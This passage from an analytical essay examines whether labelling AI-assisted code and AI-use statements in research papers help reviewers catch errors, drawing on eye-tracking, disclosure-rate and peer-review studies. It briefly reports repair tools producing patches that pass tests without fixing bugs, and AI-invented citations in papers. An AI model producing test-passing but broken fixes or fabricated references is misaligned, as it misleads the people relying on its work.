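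The second measure was the average length of reviewers' eye jumps between pauses. Khojah and colleagues interpret short jumps as careful, line-by-line reading and long jumps as skimming. The label had almost no effect on jump length (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). The researchers conclude that reviewers spent longer on labelled code but were no more thorough.

That conclusion depends heavily on the second measure. Reading a passage twice at the same pace doesn't change the length of the jumps, though most people would call it more thorough than reading it once. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, instead interpret short jumps as a sign of the disorganised searching they expect from people who distrust the code. The looking times are easier to interpret, although they could reflect either careful thought or confusion.

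The extra time may also have had little to do with AI. The label added highlighting and a prompt to otherwise plain code, and any conspicuous note might attract attention. A control label saying "Written by a colleague", with the same highlighting and a description of the task, would have helped show whether the mention of AI mattered. The study also measured attention only within the seven passages, so it doesn't show whether reviewers spent less time on the rest of the file.

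In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code, but Khojah and colleagues found that the labelled code or its prompt still briefly drew even these participants' attention. The other 12 said they had looked for different problems, depending on what they thought AI was bad at. Those who trusted AI more concentrated on style and readability, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people, so paid more attention to the quality of labelled code than to its correctness.

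Two reviewers can therefore look for different kinds of error after seeing the same label. If AI-generated code on a project mostly fails in its logic, the test manager's approach will miss the important bugs. When the label is only "AI-generated", each reviewer has to guess what tends to go wrong. Many companies' policies provide little more help, according to Khojah and colleagues, because they contain warnings to be careful but no explanation of how.

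In an earlier experiment, Bertram and colleagues asked ten students to review six patches, or small repairs, to a Java program for drawing charts. For each student, they randomly attributed three patches to an automated repair tool and three to an invented programmer. Students spent about 350 seconds on a patch with either label, but they looked more at the code when they thought a person had written the patch and more at the tests when they thought a machine had.

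This shift could help or harm a review. Automated repair tools of that period often produced patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. A reviewer who studied the tests might notice that they were too weak to catch a bad patch. Another might see that the tests covered the reported bug and approve the patch without understanding the code. Current AI agents raise a similar problem when they write both the code and its tests, since the same misunderstanding can appear in both.

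Another study from 2020, by Huang and colleagues, combined eye tracking with brain scans of 37 students. According to Rahman and colleagues, the students accepted patches slightly less often when they were attributed to a machine. Those patches were presented as the machine's work alone, whereas in the Microsoft experiment a named engineer had used AI and remained responsible for the result. Butler and colleagues suggest this difference may be another reason they found no penalty.

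### Whether reviewers catch more bugs

None of this shows that an AI label helps reviewers find bugs. Khojah and colleagues planted bugs in their files but did not score whether participants found them, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. Butler and colleagues used three pieces of code with planted bugs but reported only how many comments reviewers left, not how many of the bugs they identified. Both teams collected written comments, so they could still check them against the planted bugs.

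Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers who looked at buggy code for longer tended to find more bugs. This gives some reason to hope that longer looks help, but it doesn't show that making reviewers look longer would reveal bugs they had missed, because people also stare at a line when they have just noticed something wrong with it.

The most direct test is an experiment by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. The revision was correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. This design let the researchers measure how often people accepted incorrect revisions and rejected correct ones.

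The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but complexity did. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and there was no statistically supported sign that the AI label changed this effect. Khojah and colleagues found the largest increase in looking time for complex code. If Singh and colleagues' participants also looked longer at complex code with an AI label, there's no clear sign that the extra time helped them.

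The result doesn't prove that labels are useless. If half the participants saw an incorrect revision, only about 96 people judged one under each label, and the margin of error on the difference between labels would be up to 14 percentage points either way. An experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement like the one in the invented office example, where perfect disclosure raised the share of errors caught from 50% to 59%. Participants also judged a single proposed revision, whereas reviewers often have to search a large change without knowing whether it contains a bug.

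Bertram and colleagues also recorded whether students made the right decision about each patch. The students did so 65% of the time with the machine label and 60% with the human one, a difference far from statistically significant. With only about 30 decisions under each label, the study could have missed even a very large effect.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 students checked and repaired code written by a language model. Only some of the students knew where the code came from. According to Rahman and colleagues, knowing increased some kinds of checking and improved some measures of performance. Khojah and colleagues report that the students who knew searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments.

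The students in Tang and colleagues' study had to get the code working, so they had to deal with any problem they noticed. A reviewer, however, can approve a change after a short look and may never learn that it contained a bug. Disclosure may help more when the person who reads it also has to fix the work, but the study was small and nobody has directly compared the two situations.

### When nearly all code carries the label

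AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. If everyone there disclosed it, almost every change would carry an AI label, so the label would be little help in deciding which changes to check first. To see how quickly a label loses its value, suppose a team has the error rates and catch rates from the office example, and time to check 40 of every 100 changes thoroughly. The number of AI-assisted changes varies, everyone discloses AI use honestly, and labelled changes get the thorough checks first.

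| AI-assisted changes (out of 100) | Errors present | Caught without labels | Caught with labels | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 14 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 17 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 19 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Disclosure helps most when the number of labelled changes equals the number of thorough checks available. Beyond that point, the team has to choose which labelled changes to check thoroughly, and the label doesn't help with that choice. At 90 labelled changes, the gain from disclosure is only a sixth of what it was at 40, even though AI-assisted changes are still twice as likely to contain an error.

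A label might still help if it made people review every change more carefully. But participants in Khojah and colleagues' study saw labels on only a few passages. If a label added 40% to the reading time for all substantial code, a team would need far more review time. Reviewers who already have a backlog are more likely to stop reacting to the label.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers become less careful with AI-written code over time. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests submitted by AI coding agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025. Agents had submitted all the pull requests, so AI authorship did not distinguish one from another.

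Reviewers approved more as they gained experience. Approvals made up 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth of each reviewer's history and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The increase in approvals did not extend to human-written changes in the same projects, where the approval rate fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

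Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers look less carefully after many uneventful reviews. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more changes while inspecting them just as closely, and they interpret the fall in comments as a sign of weaker inspection. But comments mostly record problems that a reviewer found, so careful reviewers would also have left fewer comments and approved more changes if the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during the period.

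A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the idea that better agents explain the whole trend. The changes also didn't become noticeably smaller. However, reviewers might reasonably become quicker as they learn which changes they can trust. To check whether their quicker reviews are still careful, researchers would have to plant bugs in a sample of changes and see whether experienced reviewers missed more of them than they used to.

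People may react less to AI use as it becomes routine, as Schilke and Reimann expect. More specific labels would stay useful longer. Where AI writes nearly everything, a reviewer learns little from "AI-assisted" but could learn a lot from "no person has run this code" or "the AI also wrote the tests". Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools distinguish AI-generated claims from evidence validated by a person. In their survey, 29.3% of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code. These reviewers want to know whether somebody understands the change and will maintain it, which they can't learn from an "AI-assisted" label.

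### Marking lines and showing the prompt

A label can cover a whole change or mark the particular lines that came from AI. The Microsoft disclosure covered a whole change and had no detectable effect on comments, while Khojah and colleagues' labels marked particular lines and attracted attention. The two studies measured different things, and only the line labels came with highlighting and a prompt, so it is too early to conclude that marking lines works better. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of label.

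Programmers disagree about whether a record of how code was written with AI would help reviewers. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of a tool that keeps such records, one participant said the history would help them decide "which sections to look at more". Another thought it might be too complicated for a reviewer to follow, and didn't care where code came from if it worked and looked good.

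The prompt may be the most useful part of the label, because it lets a reviewer compare what the programmer asked for with what the AI produced. In Khojah and colleagues' study, 14 of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement the code should meet, seven read it as an explanation of what the code did, and two did both. Those who treated it as a requirement repeatedly looked back and forth between the prompt and the code.

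In one labelled function, for example, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin and the function's name matched, but the description inside it said it converted Celsius to Fahrenheit. A reviewer who compared the description with the prompt could see that something was wrong without checking the arithmetic. Another participant described asking an author whether they meant the code to do something different from what they had told the AI.

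Reviewers can't tell from the prompt alone whether the programmer asked for the wrong thing. If someone requests a conversion to kelvin when the program needs Fahrenheit, code that follows the prompt will still be wrong. Reviewers who check the code against the prompt may be less likely to notice this than reviewers who check it against the original bug report or customer request. The prompt could also mislead the seven participants who used it as documentation, because it describes what the code was meant to do, and the AI's code may do something else.

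Khojah and colleagues recommend storing prompts separately from the code, where reviewers can open them if they want. This would keep old instructions out of the code, and it resembles the short disclosure with optional detail that some news readers preferred. The record is harder to use when a programmer and an agent have exchanged hundreds of messages over hours of work. Few reviewers will read them all, and an AI-written summary would also need checking.

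Marking individual lines is also difficult. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that programmers often mix generated code with their own edits, so the boundary between AI-assisted and AI-written code is hard to see during a review. If a programmer rewrites half of a generated function, either label would be partly wrong. Tools could record the origin of each line, but a programmer who retypes an AI's suggestion would appear to have written it.

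Even accurate labels on AI-generated lines could lead reviewers to look in the wrong place. Some participants in Khojah and colleagues' study thought AI mistakes were more likely to appear where parts of a program interact than within a single function. For example, a generated function might expect a temperature in Celsius when an older, human-written function supplies it in Fahrenheit. Both functions could look correct on their own, so a reviewer who studied only the labeled lines would miss the bug.

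## Which researchers declare AI use and what they say

An AI label can help a reviewer only if the author supplies one. Research papers are a good place to see how often authors do, because journals and conferences began asking for AI-use statements in 2023 and many of the papers are public.

### How many papers disclose AI use

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of these policies (3,556) required disclosure, while 27 banned AI writing and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, almost 800 more journals required disclosure.

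He and Bu estimated how much authors used AI by counting the adjectives in abstracts, using a method from *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Language models use some adjectives much more often than human researchers do. The method finds the mixture of human and AI text that would best explain the adjectives in a batch of abstracts. In an invented example, "pivotal" appears in 2% of human-written abstracts, 10% of AI-written ones, and 4% of the abstracts from one month. AI text then makes up a quarter of that month's mixture, because 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. The real calculation uses all the adjectives at once.

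The result describes the whole batch and can't show which papers used AI. A figure of a quarter could mean that a quarter of the authors generated their whole abstract with AI, or that more of them used it for a few sentences. The method also can't distinguish text that AI polished from text that it wrote.

By this measure, AI-assisted writing grew by an average of about 4% a month at journals with a policy and 6% at journals without one, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.72). But this is little evidence about whether disclosure rules work. Under most of the policies, authors may use AI and need only report it, so they could comply fully while using AI more every month.

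A full-text search by He and Bu of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found that only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing.

News reports of the version published in February 2026 often give a different figure. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that one in 40 papers suspected of using AI discloses it. Both figures come from the same research. The 0.1% is a share of all papers since the start of 2023, including those written without AI. The one in 40 covers only the first quarter of 2025. It is the share of papers that disclosed AI use (0.43%) divided by the estimated share of AI-assisted text, which must have been about 17% (0.43% × 40). It is also based on only about 19 disclosures, which is 0.43% of the 4,513 papers from 2025 in the full-text sample.

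Neither figure measures how many authors broke a rule. Some journals exempt copyediting, some papers may predate their journal's policy, and a search of published papers misses disclosures made only in a cover letter or submission form. About two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of journals had such a policy, so this gives no sign that the policies increased disclosure. The comparison is rough because some journals publish many more papers than others.

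*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) found similarly few disclosures in a different database. Of around 2.6 million articles from 2024, 1,551 visibly disclosed using a language model. If roughly 10% of the articles involved AI, as Gray estimates, about one in 170 of those disclosed it.

### Asking every author

Some publishers ask every author about AI when they submit a paper. This produces more disclosures, but how many more varies a great deal:

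| Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network medical journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group medical journals, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing | 40% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026, a conference on machine learning | 64% |

The first figure comes from *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, which found that the share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. The second comes from *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues. Mohapatra and Pruthi produced the two conference figures by using a language model to find and classify 13,867 statements.

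Medical researchers probably use AI much more than they disclose. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts submitted to ten cancer journals in 2024. The detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms explain little of this. If authors at the BMJ Group used AI as often, about a quarter of those who used it disclosed it (5.7 / 23). The cancer publisher also required disclosure, and *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors complied. In the invented office example, the office lost five-sixths of the possible gain when only one in four AI users disclosed their use.

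The conferences may have higher disclosure rates for reasons other than how they asked. Computer scientists adopted AI early, and the conference papers are more recent than most of the medical ones. ICLR also had stricter requirements and harsher penalties, requiring authors to disclose any use of a language model both in the paper and on the submission form, and warning that it could reject papers that broke the rule. ICLR (2025) later announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it.

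### What the statements contain

Reviewers may learn little from AI-use statements, even at a conference where 64% of papers carry one. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5% of the ICLR statements and 81.4% of the EMNLP statements mentioned using AI to edit the paper. The next most common use was writing or editing code, at 16.1% and 23.3%. Only about 2% of statements at either conference mentioned using AI to generate synthetic data, where a mistake could undermine the results.

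Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer science researchers about what authors should disclose. The researchers rated 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, followed by developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. Editing for readability was among the five lowest-rated tasks. Ratings rose by about half a point when a person supervised the AI loosely and fell by nearly as much when the supervision was close.

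The respondents also disagreed with authors about what a statement should say. Seventy-one percent wanted it to say that the authors take responsibility for the work, but 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP statements did not. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed things the authors had not used AI for, which was the detail respondents wanted least.

Respondents volunteered for the survey, so they may care about disclosure more than most researchers do. They were also asked what authors ought to disclose, not what would help someone find mistakes. Using AI to find relevant literature scored only 2.46, but a reviewer deciding whether to check the references would want to know if AI had suggested them.

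One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It said that a language model had improved the writing, that AI had no part in the ideas or experiments, and that the authors took full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspected that the papers shared authors, but found that they didn't. A detector classified the statement as AI-generated. The statement could still be true of all 95 papers, since polishing is the use most authors report. But authors who copy a statement may not have considered whether each sentence applies to them, so reviewers have less reason to rely on what it says about the ideas and experiments.

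For its 2027 conference, ICLR has made the AI use statement a mandatory section that doesn't count towards the page limit. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose using AI for tasks such as translating, generating data, proving mathematical claims, designing experiments and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for other tasks, including editing, drafting, coding and searching the literature.

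In the example wording, which closely follows a template that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed, authors go through the required tasks and say which they used AI for, which they didn't, and which don't apply. To hide AI use in one of these tasks, an author would have to deny it, which is harder to excuse than leaving it out. Authors also describe their checks, for example by saying that two of them tested the AI-generated code. A reviewer could then see what still needs checking. The example also includes a sentence accepting responsibility, so most statements will probably have one from now on, but authors can copy it as easily as the 95 copied theirs.

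The two lists leave some gaps. An author who asks AI to find and summarise forty papers doesn't have to disclose it, although this could introduce invented references and overstated summaries. Authors must disclose using AI to "implement methods" but not to "create or edit software code", although in machine learning these are often the same thing.

### Why authors say nothing

Some authors may not know they are supposed to disclose anything, because the rules differ between conferences. ICLR's 2026 rule applied even to a single sentence corrected with AI, whereas NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, told authors in 2025 that they need not declare writing, editing or formatting that didn't affect the substance of the research. The 18 journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* shared basic expectations but were often unsure which uses authors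 needed to disclose and how much detail was enough.

He and Bu suggest that other authors fear disclosure will harm their reputation, bias peer reviewers against them, and bring stricter scrutiny. Many disclosure rules are meant to bring that scrutiny, so these authors may stay silent because they expect the rules to work as intended.

*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists likely influences drawn from earlier research, including the chance that readers will notice the AI use anyway, the punishment for hiding it, and how many other writers disclose. The last of these could keep disclosure rates where they are. An author who discloses will stand out in a journal where one paper in a thousand does so, whereas authors who don't disclose are in the minority at ICLR.

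Fear of a penalty may also affect what authors disclose. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research in which readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, which gives authors a reason to report only editing. Gray found signs of this selective reporting. In a Springer Nature survey, 28% of researchers said they had used AI for editing and 8% for generating drafts, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Among papers that disclosed AI use, about 80% mentioned proofreading or editing and 3.5% mentioned generating text, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The survey and the papers cover different people, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

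Gray also describes how words widely reported as signs of AI writing, such as "delve", suddenly became less common in papers in spring 2024, while lesser-known ones kept becoming more common. Authors may have been hiding their AI use, or they may just have learned that "delve" was bad style.

Writers may also sincerely believe there is nothing to disclose. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 Americans a short description of a text written with AI. Participants imagined being either its writer or its reader and said whether disclosure was necessary. The descriptions varied in how much the writer guided the AI, how much effort the writer made, how much AI text remained in the final version, and whether the writer could have managed without AI.

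Writers had about 80% lower odds than readers of considering disclosure necessary. If 70% of readers thought it necessary, for example, only about 32% of writers would. This estimate applies to texts in which the writer had given the AI little guidance and the other three factors were also low. When the writer had guided the AI closely, readers saw less need for disclosure and writers saw slightly more, so the two groups almost agreed. Adding the model's coefficients for that case (−1.593 + 1.547 = −0.046) puts writers' odds only about 4% below readers'.

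Readers most want to be told about AI use when a writer has let AI lead the writing, but the writers who do this see the least need to tell them. The disagreement is therefore greatest where it most harms oversight. However, the participants were imagining a situation, and the texts included cover letters and blog posts but no research papers.

### Whether writing help needs a disclosure

If most statements report polishing and most readers don't need to know about it, journals could stop asking for them. Hosseini and colleagues propose this for AI that only revises existing text. They think such help will eventually deserve too little credit to mention, and that a general statement about it doesn't tell readers what to check. Editors might still need disclosures to enforce their policies, such as a ban on AI-generated images, but Hosseini and colleagues say no journal has banned AI help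 with writing.

They also argue that a mandate increases transparency only if journals can enforce it, but journals can't, because AI text isn't always detectable. Voluntary disclosure would at least stop penalising honest authors, many of whom use AI because English is their second language.

Gray draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Readers increasingly recognise the signs of AI writing but can't tell whether AI polished a paper or generated it, so they may assume AI generated it if there is no disclosure statement. A disclosure that AI only translated the text could reassure them. Exempting copyediting also lets authors decide for themselves whether their AI use needs disclosing. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn, a research literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, similarly objects that "light editing" has no clear boundaries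 and says publishers should stop exempting it. He also calls hiding AI use a lie and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest.

Hosseini and colleagues respond to concerns about the boundary between AI editing and AI writing by arguing that AI does what people ask, so asking it to improve a sentence is different from asking it to write one. But their footnotes include a peer reviewer's example of an edit that may change the meaning. An author asks AI to shorten "we didn't find any difference between male and female participants", and it returns "no difference was found across genders". If the author meant biological sex, the edit has changed the finding. Hosseini and colleagues rightly answer that authors must check the revised text, but a reader can't tell whether they did.

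Exempting AI polishing from disclosure makes a journal's rule harder to enforce. The cancer journals' detector rarely flagged human writing, but it couldn't distinguish text that AI had edited or translated from text that AI had written from scratch. A journal that requires disclosure of every use can question any author whose flagged paper has no statement. But if the journal exempts polishing, the author can reply that AI only polished the text, and the editor can't easily show otherwise.

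But at the detector's measured error rate, strict enforcement would lead to false accusations over about 22 of every 10,000 human-written abstracts. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were also less than half as likely as others to use AI, so any penalty for disclosing it would fall mainly on researchers elsewhere.

Hosseini and colleagues have a reasonable case if the goal is to find errors. If authors no longer had to report using AI to polish their writing, most of the statements at ICLR would disappear, and reviewers could concentrate on the few that mention data or proofs. This wouldn't work if authors who generate text with AI described it as polishing, and Gray's comparison suggests that some already do.

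### When the wrong authors disclose

Truthful labels can direct checks to the safer work if mainly careful authors disclose, as the office example showed. That could easily happen with research papers. Authors who check AI's work closely know what it contributed and can describe it without embarrassment, while those who paste in its output unread have more to hide and may not remember what it did.

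Another example with invented numbers shows how many careless authors would have to disclose before the statements became useful:

| Authors | Papers | Papers with a serious error | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful AI users | 40 | 2 | 80% |
| Careless AI users | 20 | 8 | 20% |
| People who don't use AI | 40 | 4 | 0% |

About 17% of the AI-assisted papers contain an error, compared with 10% of the others. An editor would still do better to check the papers without AI-use statements first. The statements would come from 32 careful authors and 4 careless ones, whose papers contain 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 errors on average, a rate of 9%. The 64 papers without statements would contain the other 10.8 errors, a rate of 17%.

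Disclosure statements would help reviewers find errors only if more of the careless authors disclosed. If 80% of the careful authors still disclose, papers with and without statements have equal error rates when about 55% of the careless authors disclose. Below that, a reviewer who relies on the statements to choose papers does worse than one who picks them at random.

The most suggestive evidence of this problem comes from *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026), which checked the reference lists of papers at four high-performance computing conferences. It found no references in 2021 to works that didn't seem to exist. In 2025 it found 38, in 13 of 353 papers, and in one paper more than half of the references were fictitious or had altered titles. All four conferences required authors to acknowledge AI use, but no paper acknowledged using it to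 generate citations, so a reviewer who checked references only where this use was disclosed would have checked none.

In another case, the authors disclosed using AI only for grammar, but a reference to a real work contained a web link that had evidently come from ChatGPT.

Bienz and colleagues can't prove that AI invented the 38 references, and authors could have copied some of them from databases that already contained the mistake. No direct evidence shows that authors who disclose AI use are more careful in general, and the earlier finding that they did not reliably share code or data gives some reason to doubt that they are.

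ICLR's 2026 submissions could help show whether disclosure steers reviewers towards the safer papers. Bienz and colleagues cite an investigation that sampled 300 of them and found at least one AI hallucination in each of 60. If AI-use statements were less common among those 60 papers than among the other 240, that would be good evidence that it does. The comparison should separate statements that mention only polishing from those that mention finding literature, since only the second kind gives a reviewer reason to check the references.

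Editors can also look for some errors without relying on what authors disclose. Bienz and colleagues wrote a program that compares each reference with public databases, whether or not the paper has an AI-use statement. Papers often cite 30 to 100 works, and the program leaves about 5 to 10 for a person to check. It can't tell whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for. That may become the more important check, because Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a reference outright, although it still got authors' names wrong.

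## What peer reviewers do with a declaration

When authors disclose something, reviewers still have to use it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from conflict-of-interest forms, which medical journals collected long before anyone asked about AI.

### Conflict-of-interest forms at a medical journal

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading journal in its field. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts submitted between June 2014 and January 2018. The journal already required authors to list grants, consulting fees, shares and similar interests on a standard form, but showed the form only to editors.

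During the trial, software emailed the authors' answers to about half of the reviewers, within a day after they received the manuscript. It assigned the first reviewer of each paper at random and alternated after that. As a result, 888 papers had at least one reviewer who received the answers and one who didn't, so the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper. Reviewers did not know who the authors were, and the editors did not know about the trial.

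Reviewers rated how desirable each paper was for publication, from 1 to 5:

| Papers | Number | Average without the form | Average with the form | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 888 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Authors declared no conflict | 569 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Authors declared a conflict | 319 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
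| Authors declared commercial funding | 115 | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

In an earlier study, the journal's editors typically said that a rating would have to differ by 0.4 points to change their decision. The trial rules out an average fall that large, even for papers with commercial funding. The spread of ratings was also similar in both groups, so there is no sign that some reviewers marked papers down for a conflict while others rewarded the authors' honesty.

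Seven more specific ratings, such as the quality of the methods, hardly changed either. The largest difference was in the accuracy of the abstract, which reviewers scored slightly higher when they had received the form (0.10, interval 0.01 to 0.18). With eight ratings to compare, one result like that could easily be due to chance.

About a day after submitting a review, each reviewer received a survey, and 80% responded. Respondents estimated the scores they would have given in the other group. Those who hadn't received the form now saw it and imagined having had it all along, while the others imagined reviewing without it. The estimates averaged 2.67, and the actual scores averaged 2.69. This agrees with the trial but adds little to it, because the survey reminded reviewers of their actual scores and the easiest answer was to repeat them.

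Reviewers were nonetheless confident that they could use the information. Their agreement that they knew what effect, if any, it should have on their evaluation averaged 3.93 on a five-point scale. They were less confident that the typical reviewer would know how to use it, with agreement averaging 3.19.

### Why the forms made no difference

Of the reviewers who had received the form and answered the survey, 78% remembered seeing it. Reviewers also seem to have understood it, since they were more likely to agree that authors had significant conflicts when those authors had declared some. The problem seems to come at the next step toward catching an error, when the reader has to check differently.

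John and colleagues suspect that reviewers didn't know what to do about a declared conflict of interest. Reviewers could recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or ask for another expert, but there is no agreed guidance on which to choose. Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief and one of the researchers, says in UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* that even experienced reviewers usually can't describe "a specific and effective approach". The researchers suggest that editors could send papers with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or an expert in research methods.

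This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because no group of reviewers received instructions. Alternatively, most of the declared conflicts may not have mattered. The form covered any grant, so a paper with government or university funding counted as having a conflict. Only 115 of the 525 papers with declared conflicts reported commercial funding. Reviewers of papers with declared conflicts mostly disagreed that the conflicts were significant, with an average agreement of 2.11 out of 5. If they were right, they had no reason to change their scores. AI-use statements have a similar weakness, since most report only polishing.

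The trial also measured how reviewers rated papers, not how closely they checked them. A reviewer might have spent an extra hour on the statistics of an industry-funded study, found nothing wrong and given the same rating. John and colleagues did not record reviewers' time or analyse their comments, but 221 reviewers answered a question about whether the form had affected their written review, and 81% of them said it had not affected it at all. If extra checking had often uncovered serious flaws, the average rating should have fallen.

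Earlier experiments had found stronger effects. In most of them, doctors who read short, fictional abstracts found the research less credible when the authors disclosed a conflict of interest. But those doctors knew they were in a study, and they often read several abstracts in a row with different disclosures. In one experiment that showed each doctor a single abstract, the disclosure made no difference.

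Like those earlier studies, many experiments on trust in AI users give participants a short description, a prominent disclosure and little else to judge. The penalties in these experiments may shrink when the disclosure is one paragraph in a forty-page manuscript. The Microsoft code reviewers had real code to read and showed no detectable penalty, which is some evidence for this.

### Changing only the AI-use statement

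An AI may now read a paper's AI-use statement. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In it, 91.5% of reviewers under a permissive policy reported using language models, and 22.5% of those under a stricter policy reported using them in breach of the rules. Understanding the paper was one of the most common uses. Another conference, AAAI-26, attached an AI-generated review to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers.

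In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, a preliminary study from November 2026, Leysen and colleagues tested how AI reviewers respond to AI-use statements. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the mandatory AI-use section in each. To write realistic replacements, they first read the statements in 160 submissions. According to these statements, AI had at most helped with the text and similar tasks in 61 submissions, had also helped with code in 37, had contributed ideas, analysis or feedback in another 37, and had done some of the research largely on its own in 24. No authors reported working without AI.

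The researchers wrote one statement for each of these levels and added two for the extremes, no AI use and work done entirely by AI. Three more versions named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the research agent. Six AI reviewers rated the papers from 0 to 10, in steps of two. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google, and the sixth, Jev, is a decision model that gives a probability for each possible rating. Each reviewer rated every version assigned to it twice, and the language models did so both with and without writing a review first. This produced 23,652 reviews.

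Declaring AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings, compared with declaring no AI use. The average differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points. The confidence intervals exclude a penalty of more than 0.21 points.

The other two statements described an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper while the authors reviewed each step, and an AI that did all the work. The table shows how much they changed the average rating:

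| AI reviewer | Agent, rating only | Agent, after writing a review | AI did everything, rating only | AI did everything, after writing a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
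| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every reviewer rated papers significantly lower when AI had supposedly done everything. Only Jev, Sonnet and Argon significantly penalised the agent, although Haiku and Flash sometimes did when it was ChatGPT.

All five language models penalised the agent less after writing a review. Flash's penalty for a paper done entirely by AI fell from more than four points to half a point. Perhaps a reviewer that has just listed a paper's strengths and weaknesses relies less on the statement about who did the work. But some of these differences are small, and Pro penalised papers done entirely by AI slightly more after writing a review.

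Leysen and colleagues used only one wording for each level, so they can't tell which words caused the penalty. The statement that AI had done everything was also the only statement of AI use in which the submitting authors did not take responsibility for the content. A reviewer might reasonably object to that, whatever the quality of the research.

### From a lower rating to a rejection

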